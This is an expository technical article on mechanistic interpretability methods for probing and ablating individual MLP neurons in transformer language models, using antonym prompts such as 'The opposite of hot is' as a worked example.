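# Removing and setting individual neurons in language models, with antonyms as the test case

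## What a neuron is and what it means to set one

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After "The opposite of hot is", a competent model scores "cold" highest. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain such answers from the numbers inside the network. One of its simplest experiments is to overwrite one of those numbers, a neuron's activation, while the model runs and see what happens to the answer. Antonyms make a convenient test case because the prompt is short and there is an obvious wrong answer, "hot", to compare with the right one.

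Only an intervention shows what a neuron does to a model's output. A neuron that is active whenever a prompt asks for an opposite might respond to the word "opposite" and contribute nothing to an answer such as "cold". A neuron's weights don't establish its effect either. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) picked out units in four models whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. Some of these units had no effect on the models' true-or-false verdicts, and others pushed the models away from the correct verdict. To interpret an intervention, one has to know exactly which number it changes.

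### The neuron and its activation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. The model keeps a vector called the residual stream at each token position. In each block, an attention layer first moves information between positions, and then an MLP layer, also known as a feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the residual stream as a running sum of the outputs of all components so far.

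A plain MLP layer has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function f between them. If x is the vector that enters the layer, and one leaves out the constant bias terms, then

MLP(x) = f(xW₁)W₂

Here f may be ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, or GELU, a smoother version of it that GPT-2 uses. Many newer models have a gated layer with a third matrix, V:

MLP(x) = (f(xW₁) ⊗ xV)W₂

The sign ⊗ means that the layer multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared several such layers with plain ones of equal size and found that the multiplying layers predicted missing text slightly better, but it did not explain why. Llama models use the Swish function for f, and Gemma models use GELU.

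In both formulas, a neuron is one coordinate of the vector that W₂ multiplies, and its activation is the value of that coordinate at one token position on one input. For a plain layer, the activation is an entry of f(xW₁). For a gated layer, it is an entry of the whole product, including the gate. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses this gated definition for Llama and Gemma. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) applies the same convention to protein models, and *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) applies it to models that take both images and text.

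*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) counts 86,016 neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B. That is 14,336 per layer, or about 459,000 across the model's 32 layers. The language models compared in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) have from roughly 40,000 to 2 million neurons.

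ReLU activations are never negative, and GELU activations dip only slightly below zero, to about −0.17 at the lowest. In a gated layer, the activation can be strongly negative because the second factor, xV, can have either sign and nothing clips it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of a neuron's weights in both V and W₂ leaves the layer's output unchanged. The sign of a gated neuron's activation can therefore be interpreted only together with the direction of its output weights. An experimenter who assumes that a higher activation means more of the behaviour may push the neuron the wrong way.

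Some studies use "neuron" for other units. Arora and colleagues note that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after W₂ has mixed the hidden coordinates. On a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the set of units that accounts for the behaviour was about a hundred times smaller when they used activations before W₂ instead. They suspect the reason is that f acts on each hidden coordinate separately, which gives individual hidden coordinates a significance that output coordinates lack. Ahmad and colleagues study both MLP neurons and coordinates inside attention layers, which they call "OV neurons". *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) works with 9,216 "neurons", which is the number of layers in the standard BERT model (12) times the width of its residual stream (768). These are probably residual-stream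 coordinates, since that model's MLP layers have 36,864 neurons. Results about these other units may not hold for neurons in the sense used here.

### From activation to answer

Multiplying a vector by a matrix amounts to adding up the matrix's rows, each in the proportion that the vector gives. The output of an MLP layer with n neurons is therefore a sum with one term per neuron:

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

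Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢ, its output vector, is row i of W₂. The activation changes from prompt to prompt, but wᵢ is fixed after training. This view of the layer comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which compares the input weights to keys that match patterns in the text and the output vectors to the corresponding values.

After the last block, the model takes the dot product (multiply matching entries, then add) of the residual stream with a vector u for each token in its vocabulary. These dot products are the logits. Since the residual stream is a sum, a neuron's direct contribution to the logit of "cold" is aᵢ times the dot product of wᵢ with the vector for "cold". *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) calls that dot product a static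 score and the activation a dynamic coefficient. The static scores alone can be suggestive. For example, one output vector in GPT-2 had high static scores for "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

For the antonym question the useful quantity is the logit difference, here the logit of "cold" minus the logit of "hot". A neuron contributes

aᵢ × wᵢ · (u_cold − u_hot)

to it. A neuron that raises every temperature word equally drops out of this measure, which is what one wants if the question is how the model picks "cold" over "hot". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference partly because it also detects components that work against the right answer. It has a weakness that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*: the difference can grow because "cold" went up or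 because "hot" went down, so one should look at the two logits separately as well.

The exponential function converts logits into probabilities, so the odds of "cold" against "hot" are e raised to the difference between their logits. A neuron that adds x to that difference multiplies the odds by e^x.

### Overwriting an activation

The notation do(a = v), from causal inference, denotes the intervention. The model computes everything up to the neuron as usual. The experimenter's code then replaces the activation a with the value v, and all later layers compute from the altered residual stream. The weights stay the same, and the intervention changes only how much of one fixed vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues therefore treat the usual ways of "removing" a neuron as different choices of v, such as zero, the neuron's average activation, or its activation on an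 unrelated prompt.

A neuron has a separate activation at every token position, so a complete description also says which positions are changed. Without that detail, "zeroed the neuron" can refer to quite different interventions. In "The opposite of hot is", the change might matter at "hot", where the model processes the word to be reversed, or at "is", where it predicts the answer. Shilov and colleagues intervene only at the position of the prediction. Liu and colleagues set their neurons to zero at every position except the first, because activations there are extreme and changing them would damage the model in ways unrelated to their question.

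Setting a neuron's activation with do(a = v) can test whether a behaviour needs the neuron and whether driving the neuron is enough to produce it. The test for necessity replaces the activation with an uninformative value on prompts where the model answers "cold", and checks whether the preference for "cold" disappears. The test for sufficiency drives the neuron on prompts where the model would not have answered "cold", and checks whether it now does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly limits both conclusions, treating removal as evidence of necessity only for the range of prompts tried and steering as evidence of sufficiency only in the context where it worked.

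We can't infer the effect of driving a neuron from the effect of removing it, or vice versa. Suppose that two neurons each push hard enough for "cold" to make the model predict it. Then removing either one changes little, although driving either one would be enough. Something close to this happens with the word "an" in Llama-3.1-8B, where Shilov and colleagues found six neurons that together favour next words beginning with a vowel. Removing all six changed the probability of the model's top prediction by 0.42 on average, from a mean of 0.57. Removing any single one had almost no effect, so an experimenter who removed them only one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

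The opposite error is to credit a neuron with a computation that other components performed. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the combination raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring that neuron's activation on a scrambled prompt brings back "Prize" without the head, even though the neuron normally depends on the head. Similarly, a late neuron that only promotes "cold" would pass a sufficiency test on the hot-cold pair even if earlier layers had already found the antonym.

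"Sufficient" also has a stricter meaning in this literature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, but the test it describes inserts the component's activation into a run on another prompt, with the rest of the model still active. Shilov and colleagues' test is closer to the definition. They kept the six "an" neurons, plus four that are important on a large share of all prompts, and zeroed every other neuron in those six layers. This changed the top prediction's probability by only 0.08 on average. The attention layers and the other 26 MLP layers were still intact, so the result shows that the six neurons can stand in for their own layers, but not that they produce the behaviour alone.

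### A worked example with invented numbers

In an example with invented numbers, a neuron has an activation of 2.5 at the last token of "The opposite of hot is". Each unit of activation adds 0.8 to the logit of "cold" minus the logit of "hot", so the neuron contributes 2.0 to this difference. The total difference is 3.0, so the rest of the model contributes 1.0. The neuron's average activation over a broad sample of text is 1.5.

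| Activation | Neuron's contribution | Logit difference | Odds of "cold" against "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (unchanged) | 2.0 | 3.0 | about 20 to 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | about 2.7 to 1 |
| 1.5 (its mean) | 1.2 | 2.2 | about 9 to 1 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | about 148 to 1 |

"Cold" stays ahead of "hot" in every row, so an experimenter who recorded only which word won would report no effect, even though zeroing the neuron cut the odds of "cold" over "hot" by a factor of more than seven. Probabilities also mislead. If "cold" and "hot" were the only possible answers, increasing the activation from 0 to 2.5 would raise the probability of "cold" by 22 percentage points, and increasing it from 2.5 to 5 would raise it by 4, though both steps add 2.0 to the logit difference. The apparent effect also depends on the replacement value. The neuron looks two and a half times as important when its activation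 is replaced with zero as when it is replaced with its mean.

The activation would have to fall below −1.25 for "hot" to overtake "cold". A gated neuron might reach such a value, but a plain GELU neuron cannot, so setting it that low would put the model in a state that no text could produce.

The last row is weak evidence of sufficiency, since the model already preferred "cold". A better test would use a prompt such as "The oven is very". Suppose that on this prompt the neuron's activation is 0 and "hot" leads by 1.0. Setting the activation to 2.5 adds 2.0 and puts "cold" ahead by 1.0. That would be evidence that the neuron can make the model produce "cold". To find out whether the neuron has anything to do with opposites, one would still have to test it on another pair, such as "fast" and "slow".

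These sums leave out two ways the rest of the model reacts to the change. The first is normalisation. Before the model computes the logits, it rescales the residual stream according to its size, so adding a large vector shrinks the share of everything else. Geva and colleagues leave this step out of their derivation and check separately that their findings hold when it is included. The second is the later layers, which read the altered residual stream and may add something different to it. Ahmad and colleagues measured 81 later units while varying the activation of one or two influential neurons. The contribution of 68 units changed in step with the activation, and in 52 of those cases the change partly offset the intervention. The figure of 0.8 per unit, when calculated from the weights, covers only the direct path from the neuron to the logits. A neuron in an early layer may have almost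 no direct effect and still change the answer through later layers, so experimenters run the altered model and measure the difference again at each setting.

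## Finding candidate neurons from activations, weights and gradients

The direct way to measure a neuron's effect is to change its activation and rerun the model, which takes one run per change. "The opposite of hot is" has about five tokens, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons at each of them. Zeroing every activation one at a time would take about 2.3 million runs for this prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing neurons one at a time would also miss groups like the six "an" neurons, which have little effect unless they are changed together. Testing even every pair is impractical, because Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons.

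Researchers give every neuron a score that takes little compute, then intervene only on the highest-scoring neurons. The score can come from the neuron's activations, which show when it responds; its weights, which show what it adds to the residual stream; or gradients, which estimate how much the output depends on it.

### Activations: when a neuron responds

To score neurons by their activations, researchers collect prompts that call for the behaviour (positives) and prompts that do not (negatives), then measure how well each neuron's activation separates the two sets. A common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive prompt produces a higher activation than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. An alternative is average precision. To calculate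 it, researchers rank all the prompts from highest to lowest activation, find the share of positives among the prompts down to and including each positive one, and average those shares.

In an invented example, a neuron's activations are 2.5, 2.1 and 0.4 on three antonym prompts and 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 on three others. The antonym prompt has the higher activation in eight of the nine possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.89. Average precision ranks all six prompts from highest to lowest activation and, at each antonym prompt, takes the share of prompts so far that are antonym prompts. These shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and their mean is 0.92. For a neuron that doesn't distinguish antonym prompts from others, average precision is close to the proportion of antonym prompts in the set. A score of 0.5 is therefore good if one prompt in five is an antonym prompt, but no better than chance if half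 of them are.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, used average precision to look for neurons tied to a relation, such as the one between a company and its chief executive. For each of 12 relations, they wrote prompts in a fixed format, kept those that Llama-2 answered correctly, and added four times as many prompts about other relations. They averaged each neuron's value over the tokens of a prompt and selected the 3,000 neurons with the highest average precision. They then set these neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 held-out facts per relation, none of which shared a subject with the selection prompts.

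An antonym study could copy most of this design, with some changes. Liu and colleagues scored the outputs of the layer's three weight matrices separately, so their units include the two factors of a gated neuron but not their product. Zeroing either factor zeroes the neuron, but a factor may separate the prompts well when the product does not. Averaging over tokens also dilutes the signal from a neuron that responds only at the last token. Average precision gives high scores only to units whose activations are higher on the positive prompts. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary on its own, so a search for high scores alone can miss equally selective neurons whose activations are lower on those prompts. A search using AUROC can find both kinds by keeping very low scores as well as high ones, because a score of 0.05 is as informative as 0.95.

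The choice of negative prompts matters more than the choice of measure. If the positive prompts all look like "The opposite of hot is" and the negative ones are ordinary sentences, a neuron that detects the word "opposite" will get a perfect score. Each of the following contrasts helps rule out one such explanation for a high score.

| Contrast prompt | What it shares with "The opposite of hot is" | Neurons it helps to exclude |
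|---|---|---|
| "Another word for hot is" | The word "hot" and a question about words | Those that respond to "hot" or to any request for a word |
| "The house opposite the church is" | The word "opposite" | Those that detect that word |
| "Ice feels very" | The likely answer, "cold" | Those that promote "cold" for any reason |
| "The capital of France is" | The sentence pattern | Those that respond to any prompt of this form |

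The positive prompts should vary too. "Tall is to short as hot is to" requires an antonym without using the word "opposite". Word pairs used to find neurons should not reappear in the test. Antonyms work in both directions, so hot-to-cold and cold-to-hot should both be used for finding neurons or both for testing. Liu and colleagues found that their lists for "mother of" and "father of" shared 2,053 of 3,000 units, and they suggest that this may be because many of the same people appeared in both relations.

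With too few prompts, some neurons will look selective by chance. If a neuron has nothing to do with antonyms, the three antonym prompts in a set of six will still rank highest one time in 20. About 23,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would therefore get a perfect score by chance. With ten prompts of each kind, the expected number falls to two or three, and with twenty it is practically zero. However, adding more prompts of the same kind won't rule out a neuron that reliably responds to the wrong property.

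Even a neuron that tracks the right property may have no influence on the answer. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that a model can contain information it doesn't use. They studied coordinates of the hidden representations in two multilingual models, M-BERT and XLM-R, rather than MLP neurons. They ranked the 768 coordinates of a layer by relevance to a grammatical property such as tense or gender. Two of their rankings came from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. The third, called Probeless, used only the difference between a coordinate's average values for each value of the property, such as past and present tense.

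Antverg and Belinkov then shifted the top-ranked coordinates towards the opposite value of the property and checked whether only that property changed in the output, for example from "makes" to "made". The Gaussian probe's ranking was the best for reading the property from a few coordinates, but the Probeless ranking was usually better for changing the output. For Spanish gender in layer 2 of M-BERT, shifting 50 coordinates from the Probeless ranking made the intended change in 37% of predictions, while the Gaussian ranking levelled off at 25% with 80 coordinates. One probe using random coordinates, or even those ranked lowest, sometimes beat another probe using its own top-ranked coordinates. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its ranking is good, and weaker evidence that the model uses the top-ranked coordinates.

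### Descriptions of neurons in words

Researchers also try to interpret a neuron by reading the texts on which it is most active and naming what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can easily mislead, because the common theme can change with the dataset. Unit 221 in BERT's final layer was most active on questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from Quora. On Wikipedia sentences, it was most active on those about historical events, many of which began with a date. In a collection of novels, it was most active on sentences about people taking documents, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something.

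Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for individual units, 14% of the randomly drawn sets, and 82% of the sets for random directions, which mix all 768 coordinates in arbitrary proportions. Bolukbasi and colleagues partly attribute the result for random directions to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. They recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets. Their units are coordinates of BERT's final output, not MLP neurons, and the result for random directions may not carry over to coordinates that each pass through their own nonlinear function, though the problem of a narrow dataset applies to any unit.

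In 2023 Bills and colleagues automated the procedure for about 300,000 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 described each neuron in words, then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. The description's grade was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 descriptions with grades of at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only half of the inputs on which the neurons were active. Within this group, higher grades did not indicate better descriptions (the correlation was −0.1). Huang and colleagues explain how a poor description can earn a high grade.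 If a neuron responds to "2000" but GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001", the mistake lowers the grade only if "2001" appears in the five random excerpts.

Huang and colleagues inspected 100 descriptions of neurons that were also active on text outside the description, and in at least six cases that text included the opposite of what was described. A neuron described as responding to "below" also responded to "above". Another, described as responding to small or minor changes, had similar activations when the researchers replaced adjectives such as "negligible" and "minor" with "drastic" and "major". These neurons may respond to a whole scale, such as the size of a change, in which case the description was too narrow. They are not evidence of neurons that find opposites, because a neuron with the same activation for "minor" and "major" can't by itself determine which of the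 two the model outputs. The six cases also can't be used to estimate how common such neurons are, because the sample included only descriptions already known to miss some of the text that activated the neuron.

They also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that affect the model's answers. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and places, they transferred the activations of selected neurons from one prompt to another and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. On most tasks, neurons selected by their descriptions did about as well as random ones. Neurons selected by a simple correlation between their activations and the relevant words did much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by correlation accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect.

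Huang and colleagues concluded that individual neurons might not be the best unit of analysis. That conclusion now looks less secure than their criticism of the descriptions, because Arora and colleagues have used gradient scores to find small sets of MLP neurons that control behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) has since set out a common framework, with sanity checks, for methods of checking descriptions. In an antonym study, it helps to test any description on the opposites of the words it mentions, because random text rarely contains the cases that would show the description is wrong.

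### Weights: what a neuron adds

One can calculate a neuron's static scores, the dot products of its output vector with the token vectors, without running the model. The tokens with the highest scores are those the neuron promotes when its activation is positive, and those with the lowest are the ones it suppresses. To search for neurons that favour "cold" over "hot", one computes

W₂(u_cold − u_hot)

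which gives a score for every neuron in a layer at once.

This search finds neurons that promote a particular answer, so it is poorly suited to finding a general antonym neuron, if there is one. The right answer is "cold" for "hot", "slow" for "fast" and "short" for "tall", and a neuron that adds the same vector each time can't directly promote each answer only for its matching prompt. It would have to work through later layers, for example by signalling that the answer should be an opposite, and the tokens it promotes most might then be meaningless. A neuron's activation at "hot" also has no direct path to the logits at "is" and can affect them only through a later attention layer.

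The scores also leave out the activation, and a gated neuron whose top token is "cold" pushes the model away from "cold" whenever its activation is negative. Gerstner and Schütze also use the weights to compare what a neuron writes with what it reads. In a gated layer, each neuron reads two directions in the residual stream, one through the gate and one through the second factor, and writes one. They call it an enrichment neuron if it writes more of a direction it reads and a depletion neuron if it writes the reverse. In all 12 models they studied, enrichment was dominant in the early-middle layers, while later layers tended more towards depletion. A neuron that both reads and writes "cold" probably amplifies an answer that earlier layers have already produced.

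A single neuron of one of their types, "conditional depletion", might be able to reverse one pair of antonyms. Such a neuron reads a direction and writes its reverse, but only when its gate detects something else. Suppose the gate detects a request for an opposite and the direction runs from "cold" to "hot". If "hot" is present, the activation is positive and the neuron writes towards "cold". If "cold" is present, the activation is negative and the neuron writes towards "hot". This design is hypothetical and assumes that the model represents the question word and the answer word along the same direction. One could look for such neurons using the weights alone, but only an intervention would show whether they work, as with the units that Ahmad and colleagues tested.

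### Gradients: how much the output depends on a neuron

Let m be the logit difference between "cold" and "hot". The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes as a neuron's activation a changes, including the effects through all later layers. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes this rate for every neuron at every position in one backward pass.

Attribution patching combines the gradient with a contrast prompt. If a is the activation on "The opposite of hot is" and a′ is the activation on "Another word for hot is", the score is

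(a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

with the gradient taken on the first prompt. It estimates how far m would fall if one replaced a with a′. For a neuron with activations of 2.5 and 0.5 and a gradient of 0.8, the estimate is 1.6. A neuron gets a high score only if its activation differs between the prompts and the output is sensitive to it. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many neurons there are.

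Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to rank neurons by estimated effect, then measure their true effects by activation patching, starting with the highest-ranked. This identifies neurons whose estimates are too high, but it can miss important neurons whose estimates are too low. To check for these, they patch random subsets of the remaining neurons and calculate a statistical upper limit on the effect of any neuron left out.

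The estimate can be too low for two reasons. First, the gradient is the slope at one point, and a curve can be flat there and steep elsewhere. This happens especially in attention layers, when one position already gets almost all of the attention. Second, a neuron's direct effect and the response of later layers can nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron adds 5.0 to m directly and later layers respond by subtracting 4.5, so the true effect is 0.5. If the linear estimate makes the response 10% too large, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce the cancellation problem by repeating the backward pass once per layer with the path through that layer blocked, and averaging the absolute values of the results. They found less benefit when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because the cancellation tends to be specific to a pair.

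Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how large the errors are. For attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the average error on the five most important heads was 20% of the range of true effects in a task about names and 53% in a task about recalling facts. To predict such errors, they calculate the next term of the approximation, which for a single neuron is

½ (a′ − a)² × ∂²m/∂a²

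and divide its size by the size of the original estimate. A ratio near 1 means that the estimate may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose error was above 50%, though only 36% of the components it flagged were really that far off.

Adding this term to the estimate reduced the error by 72–90% for attention heads and by 56–67% for neurons measured before the nonlinear function f, but by only 2–7% for neurons measured after f. Zhang and Wang attribute the small reduction to the output being nearly linear in the activation after f, which is also why Kramár and colleagues chose to measure there. This qualifies Zhang and Wang's main conclusion that most of the error comes from later layers and not from the component itself. The later layers are the same in both cases, so if the output is nearly linear in the activation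 after f, then f must cause much of the error for neurons measured before it.

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along the path from a′ to a:

(a − a′) × ∫₀¹ m′(a′ + t(a − a′)) dt

Here m′ is the gradient at each intermediate activation. If only one neuron is changed, this integral equals the true effect exactly, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. But computing it takes several runs per neuron, which is more than activation patching needs. Practical versions change many activations together and share the runs, which makes them approximate again. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes.

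When there is no natural contrast prompt, one can set a′ to zero. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) did this for multiple-choice questions in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, applying the method to the second factor of each gated neuron in Llama-2-7B. Many high-scoring neurons promoted option letters such as "A" or common words such as "the", whatever the question. Chen and colleagues therefore lowered the scores of neurons that came up for many questions and excluded the most frequent ones. They then suppressed the selected neurons and divided the change in the probability of the right answer by the change on questions from unrelated fields. For school subjects, this ratio was 1.1 with the plain gradient scores and 5.6 with the corrected ones. Neurons selected with the plain scores therefore affected unrelated questions almost as much. In an antonym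 study, the neurons to correct for would be those that promote any adjective or any single-word answer.

RelP, short for relevance patching, keeps the cost of attribution patching but changes how the backward pass works. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ that comes from simplified rules for each type of layer:

(a − a′) × ρ

The rules hold three quantities constant at their values on the prompt: the attention weights, the factor by which normalisation rescales the residual stream, and the part of GELU or Swish that multiplies its input. For a gated layer, they halve the signal where the two factors are multiplied, because otherwise they would count the product twice. The result is a linear model that gives the same output as the original on that prompt.

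Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts about who received an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. These figures are for the summed output of whole layers, and errors for individual neurons may be much smaller. Arora and colleagues provide better evidence for neurons. They applied RelP to each MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and needed fewer neurons to account for a behaviour than with integrated gradients. However, RelP holds the attention weights constant, so it leaves out any effect a neuron has by changing which positions later heads attend to. If a neuron marks "hot" as the word to reverse, and a later head uses that mark to locate the word, RelP's estimate will omit this part of the neuron's effect.

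| Method | What it multiplies a − a′ by | Cost for all neurons on one pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Nothing, since it measures the effect directly | One forward pass per neuron and position |
| Attribution patching | The gradient on the original prompt | Two forward passes, one backward |
| Integrated gradients | The average gradient between a′ and a | Several passes of each kind, such as ten backward |
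| RelP | A coefficient from the linearised model | Two forward passes, one backward |

### Why a high score is only a hypothesis

Ranking a large number of neurons will always turn up some with large effects. Suppose the effects of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons on the preference for "cold" were pure noise, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest would still be about 4.7. If the effects simply added up, the top 100 neurons would together shift the preference by about 377, while 100 random neurons would typically shift it by about 10 in either direction. Even if a model had no antonym mechanism, an experimenter could therefore report a small set of neurons with dozens of times the effect of a random set.

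A matched random control therefore shows only that the effect does not come from disturbing just any 100 neurons. Liu and colleagues, for example, zeroed ten random sets of 3,000 units and found little change in accuracy on average, whereas zeroing the selected units reduced accuracy for most relations. However, they drew the random units from the whole model, while the selected ones were mostly in the middle layers. A stricter control would draw as many neurons from each layer as the selected set contains and change their activations by similar amounts. Antverg and Belinkov add a reversed ranking, which should do worse than a random one if the original ranking is informative. In their experiments, shifting the coordinates from the bottom of the list had no effect on the output.

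Held-out prompts help show whether the top neurons were selected because of noise or peculiarities of "hot" and "cold". If they were, their effect should largely vanish on "fast" and "slow". The experimenter has to fix the list before the test, including the number of neurons and the direction in which to change them. It also helps to test neurons that score highly for another task, such as synonyms, as a comparison, because random neurons usually aren't as influential. If the synonym neurons shift the antonym answers just as much, the original list consists of generally influential neurons, like the ones Chen and colleagues had to remove.

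## Experiments that remove a neuron's activity

Researchers test whether a model depends on a neuron by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with an uninformative value. No value is neutral, not even zero, because the activation sets what multiple of the neuron's output vector is added to the residual stream, and later layers process a multiple of zero as they do any other.

### Choosing the value to insert

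| Ablation | Value inserted | Question it answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the layer leaves out this neuron's term? | Zero may be far from the neuron's usual activation |
| Mean | The neuron's average activation on a reference set of prompts | What does its variation between prompts contribute? | The neuron may rarely take its average value |
| Resample | Its activation on a randomly drawn prompt | Does it matter that the activation belongs to this prompt? | The value may point to a different answer |
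| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on the task | How well can the model do if the activation never varies? | The constant may itself help with the task |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage that ablation can do. Deletion is the loss of the information the activation carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the inserted value, which can make later layers treat the prompt as a different one or put them in a state that no training text produced. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.5 when a prompt asks for an opposite and −2.5 when it asks for a synonym. Resample ablation will sometimes set the activation to −2.5 on the prompt "The opposite of hot is", and the model may then answer "warm". The experiment would then measure the effect of a wrong signal, which can be much worse than the effect of a missing one.

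Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, is meant to keep spoofing to a minimum. It inserts the constant

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

where M(x) is the model's normal prediction on prompt x, M(x, a) is its prediction with the activation set to a, L measures how far apart the two are, and E is the average over the prompts of the task. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other value chosen without regard to the prompt can do less damage on average. A fixed value can't beat the best fixed value, and inserting random values gives an average over fixed ones, which can't beat the best of them either.

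Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect object identification task, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They ablated whole MLP layers and attention heads (the units that work in parallel within an attention layer). For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. They conclude that spoofing accounts for most of what the older methods measure. The proportions may differ for single neurons, which add much less to the residual stream than a head or a layer does.

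Optimal ablation can also give a low score to a neuron that matters. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.5 on every antonym prompt and 0 on everything else, and makes the model answer with an opposite. If the experimenter uses only antonym prompts to find the best constant, that constant will be 2.5, the ablation will change nothing, and the neuron will appear useless. Mean and resample ablation fail in the same way if the reference prompts all ask for antonyms. Zero ablation would detect this neuron, and so would mean ablation with a reference set of mostly other text. The reference set therefore determines whether the experiment can find neurons that represent the task or only neurons that distinguish one antonym pair from another.

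Ahmad and colleagues put all these methods on one scale. Let a be the neuron's activation on a prompt, a′ its activation on a contrasting prompt, and m the midpoint between them. Inserting the value v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The dose is 1 if the activation is unchanged, 0 if it is set to the midpoint, and −1 if it is set to its value on the contrasting prompt. For a neuron with an activation of 2.5 on "The opposite of hot is" and 0.5 on "Another word for hot is", the midpoint is 1.5 and zero ablation has a dose of −1.5. Setting this neuron to zero therefore goes further than giving it the activation of the synonym prompt, and it reverses and strengthens the neuron's signal rather than removing it.

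In Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false task, mean ablation was neutral on average, but its dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 on individual pairs. The dose is large whenever the neuron's activation hardly differs between the two prompts, because the formula divides by that difference. Resample ablation varied even more. It changes almost nothing if the random prompt has the same correct answer as the original, and is close to a full swap if the random prompt has the opposite answer. Averaging over many draws mixes these two experiments.

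### States the model never meets

An ablated model is off-distribution if its internal activations form a combination that ordinary text would not produce. Training does not optimise a model to work well in such a state, so a large drop in performance may come from general disruption rather than the loss of a useful signal. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that ablation affects even the normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size. They ablated one attention head in Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where that head normally contributed most to the right answer. The factor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Dividing by a smaller factor amplifies everything else in the residual stream. Zero-ablating another head in the same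 model's last layer sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though that head had been contributing positively to it.

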